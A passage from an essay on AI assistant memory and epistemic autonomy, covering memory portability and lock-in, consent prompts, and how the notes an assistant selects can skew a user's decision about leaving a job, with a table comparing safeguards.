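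Lock-in matters for epistemic autonomy because a user who would lose too much by leaving has little power to object to how an assistant selects what they remember and revisit. Le Chat lets users export and import memories, and Google has a tool that brings memories from other assistants into Gemini. The GDPR also gives people a right to data portability, but it covers only data they provided, which European regulators interpret as excluding what a company has inferred. Users can ask to see those inferences but have no right to take them to another assistant in a usable format.

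A memory's meaning can change when its text is moved to another assistant. Frazier and Joseph point out that what one assistant records as "prefer emails that get quickly to the point" could become "ignores email niceties" in another. They suggest that the new assistant might learn by asking the old one thousands of questions, though they worry that companies would train their assistants to answer poorly. Stanford HAI instead wants common standards for permissions, sources and dates, but admits that the companies best placed to build such systems profit from keeping memories where they are.

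Letting people move their profile to another assistant makes them less dependent on one company, but it doesn't correct a lopsided profile. If an assistant has condensed three years of conversations into "unhappy at work", the next one will start from the same summary. Exporting the original conversations would at least let the new assistant select what to remember from them, and some people would be better off not transferring the profile.

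### Objections to leaving it to the user

Most of these measures depend on people using them, and past evidence is discouraging. In a 2012 study of Android's permission screens by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, only 17 per cent of participants paid attention to the screens while installing an app, and only 3 per cent of those surveyed online could correctly answer three questions about what the permissions meant. But people do use a simple control if they care about the result. About a quarter of the participants in the X experiment had already chosen the chronological feed. A single visible switch will probably help most users more than a page with dozens of settings, and the default will have a larger effect than either.

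Frazier and Joseph expect that people who have to approve every memory will either give up on the assistant or start agreeing to everything, as many do with cookie notices. Dash and colleagues found one memory for every 11 messages, and asking about each one would interrupt people far too often. If the software could recognize in advance which memories were especially sensitive or poorly supported, at most about 16 per cent of the total, it could ask only about those. That would mean roughly one prompt for every 70 messages, which most people could tolerate.

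Deferring to the user can also entrench a bias. Someone who has half decided to leave a job may tell the assistant to stop bringing up reasons to stay. Distinguishing what people do from what they want is part of the answer. Frazier and Joseph describe an agent that starts booking a table at the pub because it notices its user goes there after long days of meetings, although the user is trying to drink less. An assistant that learns only from behavior would make this mistake, but asking about the user's goals might prevent it.

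This doesn't help when the biased instruction is what the user wants. A defender of user control might object to letting a company overrule people about their own diaries, and that seems right in most cases. But the assistant can follow an instruction about what to show without hiding that it has left something out. It could omit the notes and add "Two notes left out at your request". It could also ask every few months whether the rule still applies, as Dorri and Zwick suggest for goals, because a rule made during one bad week shouldn't apply for the next three years. Nobody appears to have tested either idea with personal notes.

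Every rule for selecting notes steers the user, including showing contrary notes and ranking by recency. Showing equal numbers from each side would mislead someone whose diary has nine notes in favor of a decision and one against, while a proportional sample would mislead a parent who wrote 40 furious notes in two sleepless weeks. The company can state its rule so that the user can correct for it, and make the notes it leaves out easy to reach.

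### The diary about leaving a job

Suppose four of the job diary's five notes against leaving date from the spring, and the other six notes are recent. The measures would affect the diary's owner in very different ways.

| Measure | Effect on the person reading the diary |
|---|---|
| Asking before storing | Keeps "wants to leave" from joining the ten notes unseen |
| Showing provenance | Reveals that several complaints come from the same week |
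| Saying why a memory appeared | Reveals that the assistant favored recent notes |
| Letting users set the rule | Allows them to ask for the oldest notes as well |
| Surfacing only on request | Stops complaints from arriving on a bad evening |
| Showing neglected notes | Brings back the four notes from the spring |
| Asking the user to recall first | Gives them their own reasons to compare with the notes |
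| Letting memories expire | Removes the four notes from the spring |
| Export and memory-free sessions | Allows a second opinion from an assistant that hasn't made the same selection |

Deleting old notes conflicts with showing people the notes they have neglected. If notes expire after six months, six remain, five in favor of leaving and one against. Someone who read all six and treated them as a full record would go from undecided to about 94 per cent sure that leaving was right, a bigger shift than the lopsided selection of four notes produced. The other safeguards would not catch this, because a count would correctly show that the assistant had presented six notes out of six, and an export would contain the same six.

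The company could avoid most of the damage by keeping old notes but no longer showing them automatically, or by replacing each one with a dated line, such as "Note about your job, April, expired", so the person would know to think back to the spring. But someone who wants the notes gone because a partner might read them needs complete deletion, even if a later decision suffers. The right choice also depends on what the notes said. Praise for a manager who left in June no longer matters much, but notes about the work itself may be the most useful ones in the diary.
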